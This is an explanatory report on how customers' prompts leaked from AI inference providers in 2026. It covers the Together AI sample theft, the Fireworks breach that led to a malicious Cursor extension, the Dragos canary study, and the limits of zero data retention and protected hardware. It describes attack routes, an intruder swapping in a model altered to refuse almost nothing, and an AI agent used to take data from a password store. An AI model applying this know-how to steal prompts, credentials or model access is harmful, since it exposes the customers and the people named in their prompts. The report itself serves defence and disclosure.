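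The thieves in the Dragos study also tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting them. Criminals resell this kind of access and leave the victim with the bill, a practice known as LLMjacking. They can make money this way even if the account contains nothing worth reading. Google's security teams have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million in total at some organizations, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

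### How stored sessions led to malware at Cursor

The closest documented case began at Fireworks AI, an American inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, and ended with malware in the extension marketplace for Cursor, a coding tool.

Attackers got into Fireworks twice in October 2026. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarizes the company's notice of 9 November. On 6 October, someone used stolen internal credentials to read secrets that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Fireworks linked this breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money. On 23 October, attackers attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and the next day they used it to reach those machines and run their own program.

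In the two breaches, the attackers took billing records and, from fewer accounts, secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished models. The second breach involved tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

An attacker also obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. In *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, Cursor blames Fireworks for exposing the key but doesn't say when this happened. The key gave access to online storage that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The storage held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on the Privacy Mode setting. Cursor had permission to train models on these sessions.

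The key gave read-only access to the store, but a small number of the sessions contained unredacted credentials. Starting with those, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor used. The attacker took archived source code, customer-support emails, usage figures and summaries of some users' conversations with coding agents from these tools, along with credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

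Cursor doesn't explain how credentials from coding sessions gave access to its own tools. The simplest explanation is that some of the sessions belonged to its employees, since people who build a coding tool tend to use it.

On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to tamper with the marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons for a code editor. Cursor delivers extensions from a cache of ready copies, and the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into that cache. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, gives the period of exposure as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions during that period.

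The altered extension collected details such as the computer's name and the user's Git email address, and sent information about the computer to the attacker. It also added the attacker's login key and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. On most computers the login would have failed, because the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on the remote-login service. Removing the extension didn't always clean the computer, because it left behind scripts that kept running.

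Cursor reports that agent sessions were exposed for fewer than 0.05% of its users, and API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The attacker did not reach the production systems, the Cursor app or customers' code repositories, and the company last saw activity on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt. These are the company's own figures, but they include admissions it had little reason to invent. Although the leak affected a tiny share of users, it gave the attacker a route to several thousand others whose sessions may never have been in the store.

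Another Fireworks customer, the workplace-software company Notion, lost less dangerous records. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), they were chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. The transcripts did not include the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files an agent had opened, so they were less likely to contain secrets that users hadn't typed themselves. Most also had no label showing who wrote them. Notion still told affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

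杨 reports that Fireworks found no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from its inference service. This is consistent with the losses at Cursor and Notion, because both had supplied stored records for other purposes. As at Together AI, the leaked text came from copies kept separate from live traffic.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Together AI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| What the company stored | Samples of prompts to three models, from June and July 2026 | Coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025 |
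| Permission | "Authorization for testing purposes", from an unstated source | Permission to train models on sessions outside Privacy Mode |
| Where it kept them | Private Hugging Face repository | Store shared with Fireworks |
| How the attacker got in | Credential that a coding agent committed to public code | Access key that Fireworks exposed |
| Real credentials in the text | Under review on 22 November | Yes, in a small number of sessions |
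| What followed | Tests of credentials, including five canaries | Theft from internal tools, then a malicious extension |

Both companies had collected real sessions for engineering work, and each store could be opened with a single credential. The Cursor case shows that an attacker can get from such a store into a company's internal systems. One case can't establish how often this happens, especially since companies are more likely to publish a detailed account when an attack has reached their users.

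Together AI's customers may have had less time than Cursor's to replace any credentials in their data. Most of the Cursor sessions were at least nine months old by October 2026, and some of the credentials in them still worked. The Together AI samples may have been only days or weeks old when the intruder took them.

Nobody has publicly reported an intrusion that began with the Together AI samples. That is mildly reassuring, but such an intrusion would be hard to recognize. Someone who logs in with a valid password can look like an ordinary user, and before 21 November few customers would have had reason to trace a strange login back to a prompt. Cursor was unusually well placed to investigate its own case because it owned both the stored sessions and the systems the attacker entered, yet it still needed two weeks after its first notice to publish the whole chain of events. Together AI has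 the samples, but each customer has its own login records, so they would need to compare the two to find a connection.

### Which harms a customer can undo

Credentials are the easiest thing a prompt may contain to deal with, because their owner can revoke them. But revoking a key doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it, such as copying a database or creating a new user. If the intruder downloaded the samples soon after 14 July, any exposed credentials could have been used for about 130 days before customers who first learned of the leak from the notice knew to revoke them.

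Leaked personal data is much harder to make safe again. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read the license data of Uber drivers in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. A driver may be able to get a new license number, but not a new date of birth. The drivers also had no say in which AI company Uber used, just as a patient would have no say if a hospital sent their letter to Together AI for a summary. Removing the sender's name from a stored prompt gives limited protection, because the text itself may identify the people in it.

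A company can't take back stolen source code either, but it can reduce the damage by finding and fixing security flaws in the exposed files before a thief exploits them. How much a thief learns depends on which files the coding agent had opened. A few files from a large project may be of little use, but a single file containing an unusual pricing formula could be valuable to a competitor.

Other business secrets vary in how long they matter. A draft takeover offer loses most of its value to a thief once the company announces the deal, and a firm can change a planned price before publishing it. A manufacturing method may stay valuable for decades, and the owner can't replace it with one that works as well.

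Together AI's review of the samples matters for all of these. A customer who doesn't know which prompts the intruder took can replace every credential that might have been in them, but can't tell which patients to warn or which files to check.

### The assurances about the stolen copy

Faisal writes that Together AI has "no reason to believe" that the intruder leaked the data further, and that it "understands" that the samples have now been deleted. He gives no evidence for either statement. The company has hired an outside forensic firm and is working with law enforcement, so it may have evidence that it can't yet publish.

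It is unclear which copy the second statement refers to. Together AI could delete the samples from its own Hugging Face repository and simply report that it had done so. "Understands" makes more sense if someone else told the company about the intruder's copy. That could have been the intruder, the police or a company that hosted the intruder's server, and the claim's reliability depends heavily on which it was. An intruder's promise would be very weak evidence, since nobody can check for a second copy. The claim would be much stronger if investigators had seized the server and its logs showed no transfers out, though that wouldn't rule out a copy made before the logs began.

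Investigators can search criminal forums and marketplaces for signs that the data has spread further, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that it hasn't, because thieves also sell privately. The canaries offer a better test, since any in the samples that the intruder never tried would still raise an alarm if someone who got the text later used them. If several unrelated parties used canaries from the same samples, that would suggest the text had spread. If only one party ever used them, that would modestly support the company's view. There are no reports that Together AI or Dragos has published a comparison of who used the canaries.

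The assurance also covers less than a customer might assume, because an intruder can pass on working credentials without sharing any prompts. Greig quotes Google's researchers, who describe groups that break in and then hand the access to others to resell. The Together AI intruder tested credentials, as someone would before either passing them on or using them personally.

Early statements about the Fireworks breaches often turned out to be too optimistic. In its first notice, on 29 October, Cursor named one malicious version of the extension and said it had no evidence that others were affected, but two weeks later it named two. Notion looked into a warning from Fireworks on 2 November and found only artificial test data in the stolen set, but by 8 November it knew that customers' chats had been taken too. Neither company was necessarily careless, since both were describing what they had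 found so far.

Together AI gave its assurances while it was still reviewing the samples, so those assurances could change in the same way. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, advises customers to treat everything in the affected prompts as disclosed. This is sensible even if the intruder has deleted the samples, because the intruder had already searched them for credentials.

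## How decoy credentials revealed stolen prompts

The five canaries that the Together AI intruder tried came from an experiment led by HD Moore of Dragos, a company that mostly protects industrial systems. Constantin credits Moore with creating Metasploit, a program that security testers use to break into computers. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, and the team waited to see who would use them. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the secrets included Amazon cloud keys, passwords for logging in to remote computers, web addresses, and references to private code repositories.

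### How one canary identifies a prompt

The method depends on using each secret only once. Suppose Dragos creates an Amazon key on 14 July and puts it in a prompt for Kimi K2.6. It sends the prompt through one router to one provider, with ZDR switched on, and records these details with the key. Amazon logs every attempt to use the key. If someone tries the key on 20 July, Dragos looks up its record and finds the prompt, model, router, provider and privacy setting. Amazon's log shows the time of the attempt and the internet address of the machine that made it.

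Dragos needs no access to the provider's systems for any of this, so it can detect a theft that the provider has missed.

A single key doesn't show which company on the route leaked the prompt, because the router and the provider both handled it. Comparing routes can narrow this down. If someone uses keys that several routers sent to one provider, but nobody uses keys that the same routers sent to other providers, the leak is probably at the first provider.

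A login with a decoy password is stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a decoy web address. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to log in with a password from someone else's prompt, but software often opens links automatically, for instance to check them for malware. A visit to one of Dragos's addresses therefore shows that some system processed the prompt and opened the link, but not that a thief was responsible.

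### Tracing the companies behind a request

Dragos built a tool to find out which companies handle a request after it reaches a router. KBY Technologies quotes Moore as calling it "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through across the internet.

One of the two techniques in the Dragos version was to include the web address of an image in a request. A model that processes images needs the picture itself, so some system along the route has to download it from Dragos's server. That system reveals its internet address and the time of the download. If the internet address belongs to a company the customer has never heard of, the request has gone further than the customer expected.

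The other technique was to send a slightly faulty request. The company at the end of the route rejects it with an error message, and each router on the way back wraps that message in one of its own. The reply can therefore contain several nested error messages, which show the chain of companies that handled the request.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. Some of these systems may be harmless, such as a rented server that a known provider uses to download images. But customers can't check the privacy policy of an unidentified company. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one seller was inserting about 1,000 hidden tokens into every prompt.

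### Three breached providers

Moore found evidence that attackers had stolen data from at least three inference providers, starting in mid-July. The largest theft was in late October, when they took a couple of hundred Amazon keys. Dragos had sent each key to the same provider in a separate request, during a few short windows. The attackers got every request Dragos sent in those windows.

Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. A rejected request can reach the gateway without getting to an inference server, so Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies considers this the most important detail for anyone who buys inference, but points out that it is Dragos's interpretation and not a confirmed cause.

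The attackers kept using the keys they had stolen. According to Faisal, someone first used one key the day after Dragos sent it out on 21 October, and was still using it three weeks later. In all, the attackers made tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. One attacker seems to have been behind two of the breaches, because someone used keys from both providers together from one rented server. On 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for finding ways into computer systems, but only to check that stolen keys still worked.

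The providers handled Dragos's prompts alongside real customers' requests, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

### Leaks without a break-in

Other people obtained canaries without breaking into anything. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, sellers could read customers' prompts by turning on ordinary logging. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) quotes Moore as saying that they only had to "list a model at the lowest price, enable request logging, and wait".

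The sellers Dragos caught appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, manually tried to log in with passwords from two prompts, then tried several Amazon keys from the same computer. One of those keys had passed through the router whose operator was forwarding customers' traffic to the marketplace without telling them. The operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. Cornelißen adds that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, so the owner of a stolen key may be paying to process another victim's prompts.

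Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI lab had opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. The systems also opened addresses in some prompts sent to American providers that resell the models. Dragos hasn't named the lab, though MiniMax has since acknowledged that its security software visited addresses in forwarded requests. The Hacker News reports that a large American provider was also still visiting a secret address more than two months after a single request to its search service.

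An automatic visit is weak evidence that a person has read a prompt, but Dragos found stronger evidence in one case. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened the link on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted the full link was working from a stored copy of the prompt.

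### Whether Together AI is one of the three

Neither Dragos nor Together AI is reported to have said whether Together AI is one of the three breached providers. The canaries are the best reason to think it is. When the intruder tried five of them, Dragos would have seen the attempts, and its records would have linked them to Together AI. It would be odd for Moore to find five stolen secrets from one provider and leave that provider out of the count.

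Together AI must also have learned about the five canaries from someone else, because the attempts to use them left no trace in its own systems. The simplest explanation is that Dragos told the company, as it told the three breached providers in November, but investigators could also have found a list of tested credentials on the intruder's server.

The dates also fit, since the earliest breach goes back to mid-July and the last main sampling day was 14 July. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dragos only began sending prompts in July, so any theft already under way would have seemed to start then.

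According to Moore, "none of the three providers knew about their breach until we notified them". Together AI says its own scanning caught the exposed credential. Both statements can be true, because Together AI may have found the credential and reversed the commit without learning of the download until November.

The details of the breaches fit Together AI's account less well. The late-October theft can't be the one Together AI describes, since it reports losing only samples from June and July. In the other two breaches, Dragos had marked some of the stolen requests ZDR. If Together AI was one of those two providers, its samples probably included requests marked ZDR, but Faisal doesn't mention any when describing the notice. Moore may also have counted only break-ins to systems that handle live requests, whereas Together AI lost stored copies from another company's site. The total was "at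 least" three, so Together AI could be a fourth case.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, cites a post on X and says the three providers OpenRouter dropped were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter's traffic figures partly support this, since they show no traffic to Phala after 11 November. If Miller is right, OpenRouter did not drop Together AI. That doesn't settle which provider was breached, because it could have kept a breached provider that had fixed the problem and dropped another for breaking OpenRouter's data policy without any break-in. Atlas Cloud may have been dropped for that reason. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that Atlas Cloud's warning to customers concerns three MiniMax models that it resells, which points more to forwarded requests than to an intruder.

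Several providers have described incidents of their own:

| Provider | What it reported | Affected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded stored prompt samples | Mostly 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An intruder took over an inference server and could read requests | 21 October to 8 November |
| NEAR AI | An intruder broke into an inference server between 6 and 8 November and could have read requests | 8 November |
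| Novita | It forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax | No dates given |
| StreamLake | A configuration error may have exposed requests for MiniMax models to third parties | Before 22 October |

Dragos's three providers may be Together AI, Phala and NEAR AI, the only ones in the table that reported a break-in. Phala's dates match the key that Dragos sent out on 21 October, and Miller treats its breach as one that Moore's study uncovered. But 杨 (2026) notes in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* that not every provider involved has published a notice, so some of the three may be missing from the table. Together AI is more likely than not to be one of them.

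### What the five canaries prove

The attempts to use the five canaries show that whoever tried them had either read the prompts containing them or had software search those prompts for secrets. A record of the download would not show this, because someone can download files without ever opening them.

The canaries could also help date the theft. Dragos knows when it sent each one and when someone first tried it. If the intruder took everything in one download, the download happened after Dragos sent the last of the five and before anyone tried any of them. Together AI's public dates leave a window of more than four months for the theft, which Dragos's records might narrow to days.

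If Together AI is the provider whose breach goes back to mid-July, and the intruder first tried a canary then, the intruder would have had the samples very soon after 14 July, and the credential would already have been public. If mid-July is only when Dragos sent the stolen prompts, the download could have come months later.

Dragos began in July, so none of the five canaries can have come from the samples of 24 June. They are therefore not direct evidence that the intruder searched the June samples, although an intruder looking for credentials had no obvious reason to skip those samples. All five canaries could have come from a single test prompt, because Dragos put a set of canaries in each prompt.

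The five attempts don't show how many real credentials the samples contained, but Together AI could use the canaries to estimate what share of those credentials the intruder tried. With a list from Dragos, it could count the canaries in the samples. If there were 50, the intruder probably tried about a tenth of the real credentials of the same kind. If there were only five, the intruder tried every canary, and customers should assume that their own keys were tried too.

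Five credentials are a small sample. An intruder with a 55% chance of trying each one would still try all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The comparison also works only if the credentials are equally easy to find, and a password is harder to pick out of a prompt than an Amazon key.

### Limits of the method

A prompt may have been stolen even if nobody uses the canary credential in it, because a thief might want source code and ignore the keys, or save the keys for later. The count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum.

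The chance of missing a theft depends on how much the thief takes. Suppose a thief gets a random share *s* of a provider's requests and tries the secrets in a share *t* of those. If Dragos has sent that provider *n* prompts, the chance that the thief uses none of its canaries is (1 − *st*)ⁿ. If the thief copies everything and tries secrets from half the requests, the chance is below 0.1% after ten prompts. If the thief gets a thousandth of the requests and tries every secret in them, the chance is still 37% after 1,000 prompts, and Dragos would need about 4,600 to bring it below 1%. These figures are illustrative, but the method is much better at catching someone who copies live traffic than someone who steals a small set of samples, as happened at Together AI.

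Thieves can also learn to avoid decoys. An Amazon key encodes the number of the account it belongs to, so a thief with a list of known decoy accounts could discard their keys without trying them. The attackers Dragos caught evidently didn't do this, but they had less reason to suspect a trap than thieves do now that Moore has published the study. OpenRouter is adapting the method for its own continuing tests, which will catch fewer thieves if they learn to recognize the test prompts.

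The study's three breaches don't show how common these thefts are across the industry, because Dragos did not choose the services to test at random. Counting breached providers also ignores their size. Phala belongs to a group of providers that use special hardware to keep prompts private, and Miller puts the whole group's share at 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. A breach at one of them would expose far fewer prompts than a similar breach at a large provider.

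Dragos sells security products and benefits from the publicity a study like this brings. Outsiders also have to rely on its reading of its own logs. But other companies have confirmed parts of that reading against their own interest. Together AI acknowledged that its intruder had tried Dragos's canaries, and OpenRouter dropped three of its suppliers after investigating. Neither company's statement covers the wider findings, such as the several hundred routes with an unidentified system, and no one outside Dragos is reported to have checked those.

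## What zero data retention can and cannot prevent

Since the leak, Together AI has made ZDR the default for new accounts. It advises existing customers who send sensitive prompts to turn the setting on, according to Faisal.

### Together AI's setting

Before the change, storage was on unless an organization's administrator turned it off, so one administrator at the insurance firm controlled the setting for all its programmers.

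If the firm opened its account in March, it still has the old default unless someone has changed it. Faisal mentions no plan to switch existing accounts automatically. The new default therefore does not help current customers who have never looked at the setting, and they are the most likely to have storage on without knowing it.

The setting covers new prompts and responses, but Faisal doesn't report whether turning it on also deletes those the company has already stored. A customer who wants the stored ones deleted should also use the separate deletion option.

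Faisal also does not report any statement from Together AI on whether it excluded ZDR accounts from the samples it collected in June and July. The advice to turn ZDR on suggests it would have helped, but a company might give the same advice after any prompt leak. If engineers took the samples from stored prompts, the samples would have contained nothing from ZDR accounts. If they copied live requests, those accounts would have been included unless someone wrote a rule to skip them.

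Dragos may be able to answer part of this, because it recorded the privacy setting it used for each canary. If any of the five canaries the intruder tried came from a request marked ZDR, the sampling did not exclude such requests. If all five came from ordinary requests, that would prove little, since they could have come from a single prompt.

### Stored copies and live requests

If a provider honors zero data retention (ZDR) everywhere, including in the test data its engineers collect, it has no stored prompts from ZDR customers for a thief to take. That would have protected those customers from the theft Together AI describes.

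Some definitions of ZDR don't require zero retention everywhere. OpenRouter's documentation makes an exception for essential safety checks, according to 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. It also treats ZDR as separate from a weaker arrangement in which a provider doesn't train on prompts but may keep them to investigate abuse.

ZDR can't stop an attacker who copies requests as they arrive, because deleting the prompt afterward has no effect on the attacker's copy.

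According to Phala's preliminary incident report, an attacker took over an inference server that Phala had put into service without all its usual protections, and could read requests during processing. Cornelißen identifies the affected requests as those sent to the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 through OpenRouter from the start of 21 October until 05:35 UTC on 8 November. Deleting these requests on time would not have stopped the attacker from reading them.

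Dragos found requests marked for zero data retention among the stolen ones in two of its three breaches. Either those providers had kept copies they promised not to keep, or the attackers read the requests during processing. The finding doesn't show which happened, so it doesn't prove that the providers broke their promise.

In the third breach, the attackers apparently copied requests on arrival, before any model ran. KBY Technologies infers that this was also before the provider applied retention settings. If so, no setting customers chose could have protected them. According to The Hacker News, Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

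Another provider had an intruder with extensive access in the same month. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that someone replaced one of its models with a copy altered to refuse almost nothing, and that the copy answered customers for about 53 hours. Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded prompts, but retention settings would not have prevented it.

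ZDR still limits how much a live intruder can take. Suppose a provider normally keeps prompts for 30 days, and an intruder can reach both stored prompts and incoming requests for 18 days, about as long as the exposure at Phala. The intruder can take 48 days of prompts without ZDR, but only the 18 days of live requests with it.

### Requests forwarded to MiniMax

A provider that keeps no prompts can still send them to a company that does. Novita says in its notice that it forwarded requests to MiniMax because of a routing error. According to Cornelißen, Novita said that third parties may have read or stored the contents.

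OpenRouter had learned of similar forwarding elsewhere. On 21 November it began emailing paying customers whose requests had gone to MiniMax models, and several recipients posted the email online. According to 송, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake had told OpenRouter that they forwarded requests for these models to MiniMax.

The email also says that someone or something opened the secret web addresses in a researcher's test prompts 40 to 130 hours after the requests, whether MiniMax had received the prompts directly or through one of the three providers. With one exception, the same test with other models at those providers led to no visits. This suggests the visits came from MiniMax. Nobody used the Amazon keys that were also in the prompts, so there was no sign of the credential theft that Dragos saw in its three breaches.

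Dragos didn't name the Chinese lab in its study, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which Dragos identified it as MiniMax. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) dates that report to 26 November. Privacy settings made no visible difference at MiniMax, whose systems opened addresses from about two-thirds of the test prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection", compared with more than half overall.

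MiniMax had published its explanation two days earlier. As *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* recounts, the company's security monitoring system extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, saved the addresses in a log and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says that it recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, and found no sign of prompts or responses reaching third parties in the requests it checked. It has deleted the web addresses from the log and turned the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

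This explanation fits most of the evidence. A scanner working through a saved list of addresses could easily open one several days late without anyone having kept the whole prompt. The log might also explain the link in the Feishu chat. Dragos inferred that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the prompt, but a copy of the log would also have contained the full link.

It is harder to explain why, after the visits stopped on 22 October, Dragos saw attempts to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax's models. The Hacker News reports that these attempts came from a different cloud service. According to The News International, MiniMax did not comment on the download attempts or the Feishu chat. 송 also cites a report that MiniMax connected its storage of prompts to Chinese rules on content moderation, which would mean that MiniMax kept more than addresses.

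MiniMax had told StreamLake that content moderation was on before 22 October and that it turned on ZDR afterward. Together with the date the visits stopped, this suggests that the setting that mattered was the one at MiniMax, where the requests ended up, and customers of the other providers had no control over it.

The News International reports that Atlas Cloud has stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. Atlas Cloud tells customers to assume that outsiders have seen any secret they sent to three of the models (M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash), and to search both prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private addresses. Outputs can contain secrets because a model asked to fix a script will often repeat it, including any password in it. The advice is more cautious than MiniMax's account of what it recorded would require, but replacing a password is much less work than dealing with a break-in.

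### How a router handles a privacy flag

A customer who sends requests through OpenRouter can set `provider.zdr` to "true" so that OpenRouter sends them only to endpoints it lists as ZDR. A second field, `provider.data_collection`, defaults to "allow", and changing it to "deny" excludes providers that may store data. The account setting that opts out of training is weaker than either, because it still allows providers that keep prompts for other purposes.

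These fields choose a route, so they protect the prompt only if OpenRouter's list is accurate and the provider at the end of the route behaves as listed. The request normally arrives under OpenRouter's key, so the provider applies its settings for OpenRouter's account. If the provider forwards the request under its own key, the next company applies its settings for that provider.

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's letter through OpenRouter with `provider.zdr` set to "true", which requests zero data retention. OpenRouter chooses a provider that has promised not to store prompts. The provider keeps that promise but passes the letter to the model's developer through a provider account that has storage turned on. The developer, a company the hospital didn't choose, now has a copy of the letter.

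When OpenRouter dropped three providers on 22 November, 125 endpoints lost ZDR status. Some belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, but OpenRouter removed others as a precaution, so losing the status doesn't show that a provider stored anything. OpenRouter restores the status only after providers give assurances and pass validation. Until then, customers who require ZDR have fewer endpoints to choose from, which may mean higher prices or no provider for some models.

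OpenRouter says it has notified all potentially affected customers, including those whose providers have published nothing. The emails about MiniMax listed how many requests the customer had sent, which providers had handled them and over what period. These details are more useful than a general warning because a customer can check its own logs for that period and see which credentials to replace.

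OpenRouter said the findings "did not show any breach" of OpenRouter itself, but they came from Dragos's tests, which could miss someone who only read prompts. OpenRouter is also checking network routes for providers that forward requests to third parties. Until it finishes, its list depends heavily on what providers have told it.

### Alternatives and their costs

No other measure is as cheap as a setting, but several protect against losses that ZDR can't prevent.

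| Measure | Thief takes a stored copy | Attacker copies live requests | Provider forwards requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR, if honored | Protects | No protection | No protection |
| Direct contract | Protects only if it includes ZDR | Fewer companies to attack | Removes the router, but the provider may still forward |
| Removing secrets first | Protects the secrets removed | Protects the secrets removed | Protects the secrets removed |
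| Self-hosting | No provider has a copy | No provider receives requests | No provider receives requests |
| Protected hardware | Protects if the approved code stores nothing | Protects unless the code has a flaw | Protects if only the approved machine can decrypt |

Dragos says buying directly from the company that runs the model gives the smallest exposure available without self-hosting. The customer loses the router's price comparisons and automatic switching when a provider fails, but it controls its own account settings and can ask for a contract that names every company allowed to handle its requests. Such a contract mostly provides a remedy after the fact. Novita could still have forwarded a direct customer's requests by mistake, and requests from a direct customer of Together AI with storage on could have been in the samples.

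Customers who keep using a router can choose the providers themselves and check that changing a privacy setting changes where requests go. Dragos also advises them to avoid reseller marketplaces, and suggests that developers put their own canaries in prompts. Canaries won't prevent a theft, but they might have alerted a Together AI customer to the leak before the company's notice did.

Removing secrets from a prompt before sending it protects them whatever happens to the prompt later. In *Dragos Canary Study*, McDaniel (2026) argues for doing this on the developer's own laptop, because a privacy flag binds only the first company to receive the request. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for this, but the argument is sound. McDaniel cites a case that Microsoft observed, in which an AI agent went from scanning GitHub to taking data from a company's password store in about five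 minutes, faster than any customer could replace a key after hearing of a leak.

These tools can miss passwords, as the scanners in Apiiro's study did, so keeping the password out of the model's reach is safer. The insurance firm could have a local program log in to the database, so that the coding assistant sees only the program's name and its results. None of this helps a hospital that sends the model a patient's letter, because the sensitive part is the text the hospital wants the model to read.

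Some governments deal with that problem by restricting what staff may send. Since October 2023, Taiwan's cabinet has barred its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information. It lets them share more with closed models running on its own premises, depending on how the material is classified, once the environment has been confirmed secure. In July 2026, Hong Kong's government issued a similar rule for classified and personal data on external and public AI platforms.

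Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on the customer's own machine, for instance with the free programs Ollama or llama.cpp. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Over three years, that is about $193 a month, not counting electricity and maintenance time. Running a model as large as Kimi K2.6 would probably require much more expensive hardware. Dragos concludes that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work. The customer also has to secure the machine and check that the model is running locally, since Ollama has a cloud mode that sends prompts elsewhere.

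### Protected hardware

Protected hardware is meant to give a customer the same privacy on a provider's server as on its own machine. The processor sets up a sealed environment whose memory even the server's operator can't read, and signs a certificate identifying exactly which code is running inside. The customer's software checks the certificate, encrypts the prompt so that only that environment can decrypt it, and sends it.

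If the code is public and contains nothing that saves prompts, the certificate is evidence that the provider is honoring ZDR. Miller explains that such systems are meant to let customers check the policy without having to trust the provider. An engineer at such a provider could not have copied requests into a separate repository, as Together AI's engineer did, without changing the code and therefore the certificate.

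Two providers of this kind reported break-ins in November, and both cases show how the protection can fail. According to Miller, Phala's breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the protection was not active. The attacker also got in partly through a monitoring dashboard outside the sealed environment. An open-source developer had previously reported production traffic passing through software in the same mode. A customer who checked certificates directly might have noticed, but the affected requests came through OpenRouter, which customers would ordinarily rely on to check.

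At NEAR AI the protection was on, but the approved code was flawed. SGLang, the program that runs the models, has a model-update function that can run incoming data as code. The function is supposed to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach the function. The attacker could then run code inside the protected environment, where confidential requests were readable. A valid certificate would not have warned anyone, because it would have correctly identified the flawed program.

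NEAR AI's incident report acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the server's operator and host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running on the server. The company fixed the flaw on all its servers. It also found that two customers' API keys had been exposed in logs, which a promise not to retain prompts and responses may not cover.

Public code gives outsiders a chance to find such flaws before attackers do. The app maker teemoon began reviewing NEAR AI's software in July and pointed out in August that the SGLang controls had no password. In September it noted that only the proxy separated them from the internet. It missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy, both of which the attacker needed.

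Miller found only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that Phala and NEAR AI build on, and no program that pays outsiders to report flaws in it. Volunteers do most of the checking. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness at Venice, which resells protected inference. Venice's server handles the key that encrypts the model's answers, so an insider or intruder there could substitute another key and read the answers.

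## When customers were told and what Together AI changed

Together AI published its notice on a Saturday, two days after Dragos published its study. According to Faisal, the company had hired an outside forensic firm, was working with law enforcement and planned to contact affected customers directly. It had found no evidence that any other prompts had leaked, and it was still reviewing the samples for sensitive personal information and other customer data. Chief executive Vipul Ved Prakash apologized and said the company remained committed to improving its security.

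The notice listed the models and days involved, but customers had to wait for a message to learn whether the intruder had taken their own prompts. Together AI normally can't identify customers who came through a router, so the router has to pass the warning on, as OpenRouter says it has done. Any of the router's users who make a coding assistant then have to warn their own customers.

Some other providers have disclosed more about the scale of their incidents. NEAR AI, for example, reported that an intruder had downloaded account details for about 100 users and data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents on an older system. Faisal's account of the Together AI notice contains no such numbers.

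### How long customers waited

The company's delay should be measured from when it learned of the download, not from the age of the prompts. Faisal's account gives no date for the download or its discovery. The table shows how much the length of the delay depends on the missing dates. All the dates in it are invented except that of the notice, 21 November.

| Download | Together AI learns of it | Time to discover the theft | Time from discovery to notice |
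|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 16 July | 1 day | 128 days |
| 15 July | 10 November | 118 days | 11 days |
| 1 November | 10 November | 9 days | 11 days |

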